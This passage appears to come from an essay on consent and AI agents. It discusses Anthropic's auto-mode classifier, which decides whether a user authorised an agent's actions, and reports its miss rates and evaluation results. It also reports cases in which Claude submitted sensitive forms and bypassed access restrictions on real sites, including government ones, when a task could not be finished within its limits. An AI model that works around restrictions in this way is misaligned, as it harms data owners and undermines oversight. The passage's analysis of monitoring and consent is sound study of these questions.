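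Anthropic's rules for the classifier draw much the same distinction as the philosophers do. The classifier must decide whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action is related to the user's goal. Whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who asks the agent to "clean up my branches" (old copies of the code) has not authorised it to delete a batch of them. "Can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this, because the job might have belonged to somebody else.

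The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these because they could include a claim that the user had "implicitly approved" something earlier, which could mislead the classifier. This precaution is sensible because an agent's account of what its user would surely accept deserves no more weight than an accused's speculation about what the complainant was thinking. The Canadian court that convicted Ewanchuk would not let an accused rely on such speculation.

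Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user allowed, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly took something the user had said as permission for it. For example, a user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval of the new one. Maya's shift app made a related mistake when it treated her yes to one Saturday as evidence about all the others.

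In Anthropic's later experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different kinds of work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Still, the evidence suggests that the classifier protects most users better than manual approval does.

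Protecting a user from harm doesn't establish their permission, however, because they might have refused even a harmless command if asked. Auto mode lets such commands through, on the reasonable assumption that people who give an agent a task expect it to take ordinary steps without asking. But its classifier is designed never to approve certain risky actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party, so a user who wants this done has to leave auto mode or do it themselves. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

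### Permission that the user cannot give

Sometimes a user would gladly grant a permission that is someone else's to give. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites and computer systems. In some cases it submitted a sensitive form. In others it bypassed a restriction to reach data available only to people who had paid or had special access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, and it informed the agencies.

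In most of the cases, Claude could not finish a task within its limits, and it worked around a limit when it should have stopped. It was trying to get a result that somebody had asked for, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing a purpose of its own.

Better predictions of what the user wanted would not have helped, because he presumably did want the data. Even if he had told Claude to get it by any means, Claude would not have had permission, because the data's owner had restricted access to it and only the owner could lift that restriction. The passer-by who called out "take the ladder" could not give permission either. An agent therefore has to track who can permit an action as well as whether its user would like the result.

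Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what Claude was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures. That seems likely, but people give vague instructions every day, so an agent must also be able to recognise restrictions that nobody has mentioned. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after finding these cases.

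### Having an agent and having it switched on

People also need to decide whether they want an agent at all, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls that would let them do so. The paper separates agreeing that a company may *add* an agent to one's software from agreeing that the agent may be *active* in the background. Someone might be glad to have an assistant in her email program for the days when she needs it, but not want it reading her email on other days. If an update installs the assistant and switches it on, the company has made both decisions for her. If she opens the assistant and gives it a task, she has permitted it to work on that task and doesn't need to approve its presence separately.

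Further controls cover what the agent may do after it has finished. A user could require it to leave, let it stay but not start anything by itself, or let it start things by itself but not spread to new applications. Kochar and colleagues call all of these "preferences", which is slightly misleading because a user who switches an agent off is telling it what it may do, whether or not she dislikes it.

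The researchers built eight prototypes to test whether such controls would work. In one, a person signs up for a productivity assistant and agrees to let it use her files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that can send email and another that tracks her behaviour. The controls keep both tools off until she approves them; otherwise, they would be available immediately, as if her original agreement covered them.

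In another prototype, an agent books a weekend trip. When the user has set no rules, the platform's default settings count as her consent, and four of the six actions go ahead without her approval. When she has set rules, the agent must ask before doing anything she hasn't explicitly allowed, and if she isn't available to answer, it doesn't act.

Kochar and colleagues let users sort decisions into groups and say which groups an agent may handle alone, but they add that an agent may not express preferences on a user's behalf. Under these rules, a predictor like Wu and colleagues' could decide individual requests within a group that the user has handed over. It could not choose which groups to hand over, however well it could predict her choice, because every later decision it makes depends on her having made that one. The drawback is that users have more settings to manage, and Kochar and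 colleagues admit that too many could produce another flood of requests like the cookie notices on websites.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation defines consent as an indication of a person's *wishes*, but it requires the person to signify agreement by a statement or "a clear affirmative action". A company therefore can't treat wishes it has merely inferred as consent. The regulation's preamble adds that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Consent must also be freely given, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

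Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, as Kochar and colleagues note. An airline, for example, can use a passenger's name because it needs the name to carry out its contract with him. But when a company does rely on consent, the user must take some action to give it. Choosing to delegate can meet that requirement, but a prediction that the user would agree cannot. Even then, a single general instruction to "decide for me" may not be specific enough to cover companies and purposes the user has never heard of.

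In practice, this matters most for default settings, because most people never change them. Kochar and colleagues examined 30 AI products and found that only 40% of the documented controls stated the default. They cite Claude Code as having weaker controls than they propose, because a classifier now approves actions unless the user chooses otherwise. Since August 2026, people on most individual and team plans who had never chosen a setting have received a notice, and their new sessions have started in auto mode. In October Anthropic announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps.

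Some of these users read the notice, thought it a good idea and carried on. They have delegated the decisions as clearly as if they had pressed a button. Others closed the notice without reading it, just as they used to approve commands without reading them. They are probably safer than before, but they have not agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic could have asked all users to choose between the two modes before their next session. This would have added one question per user, while auto mode removes many, and users would have seen it before they had any reason to be tired of answering.
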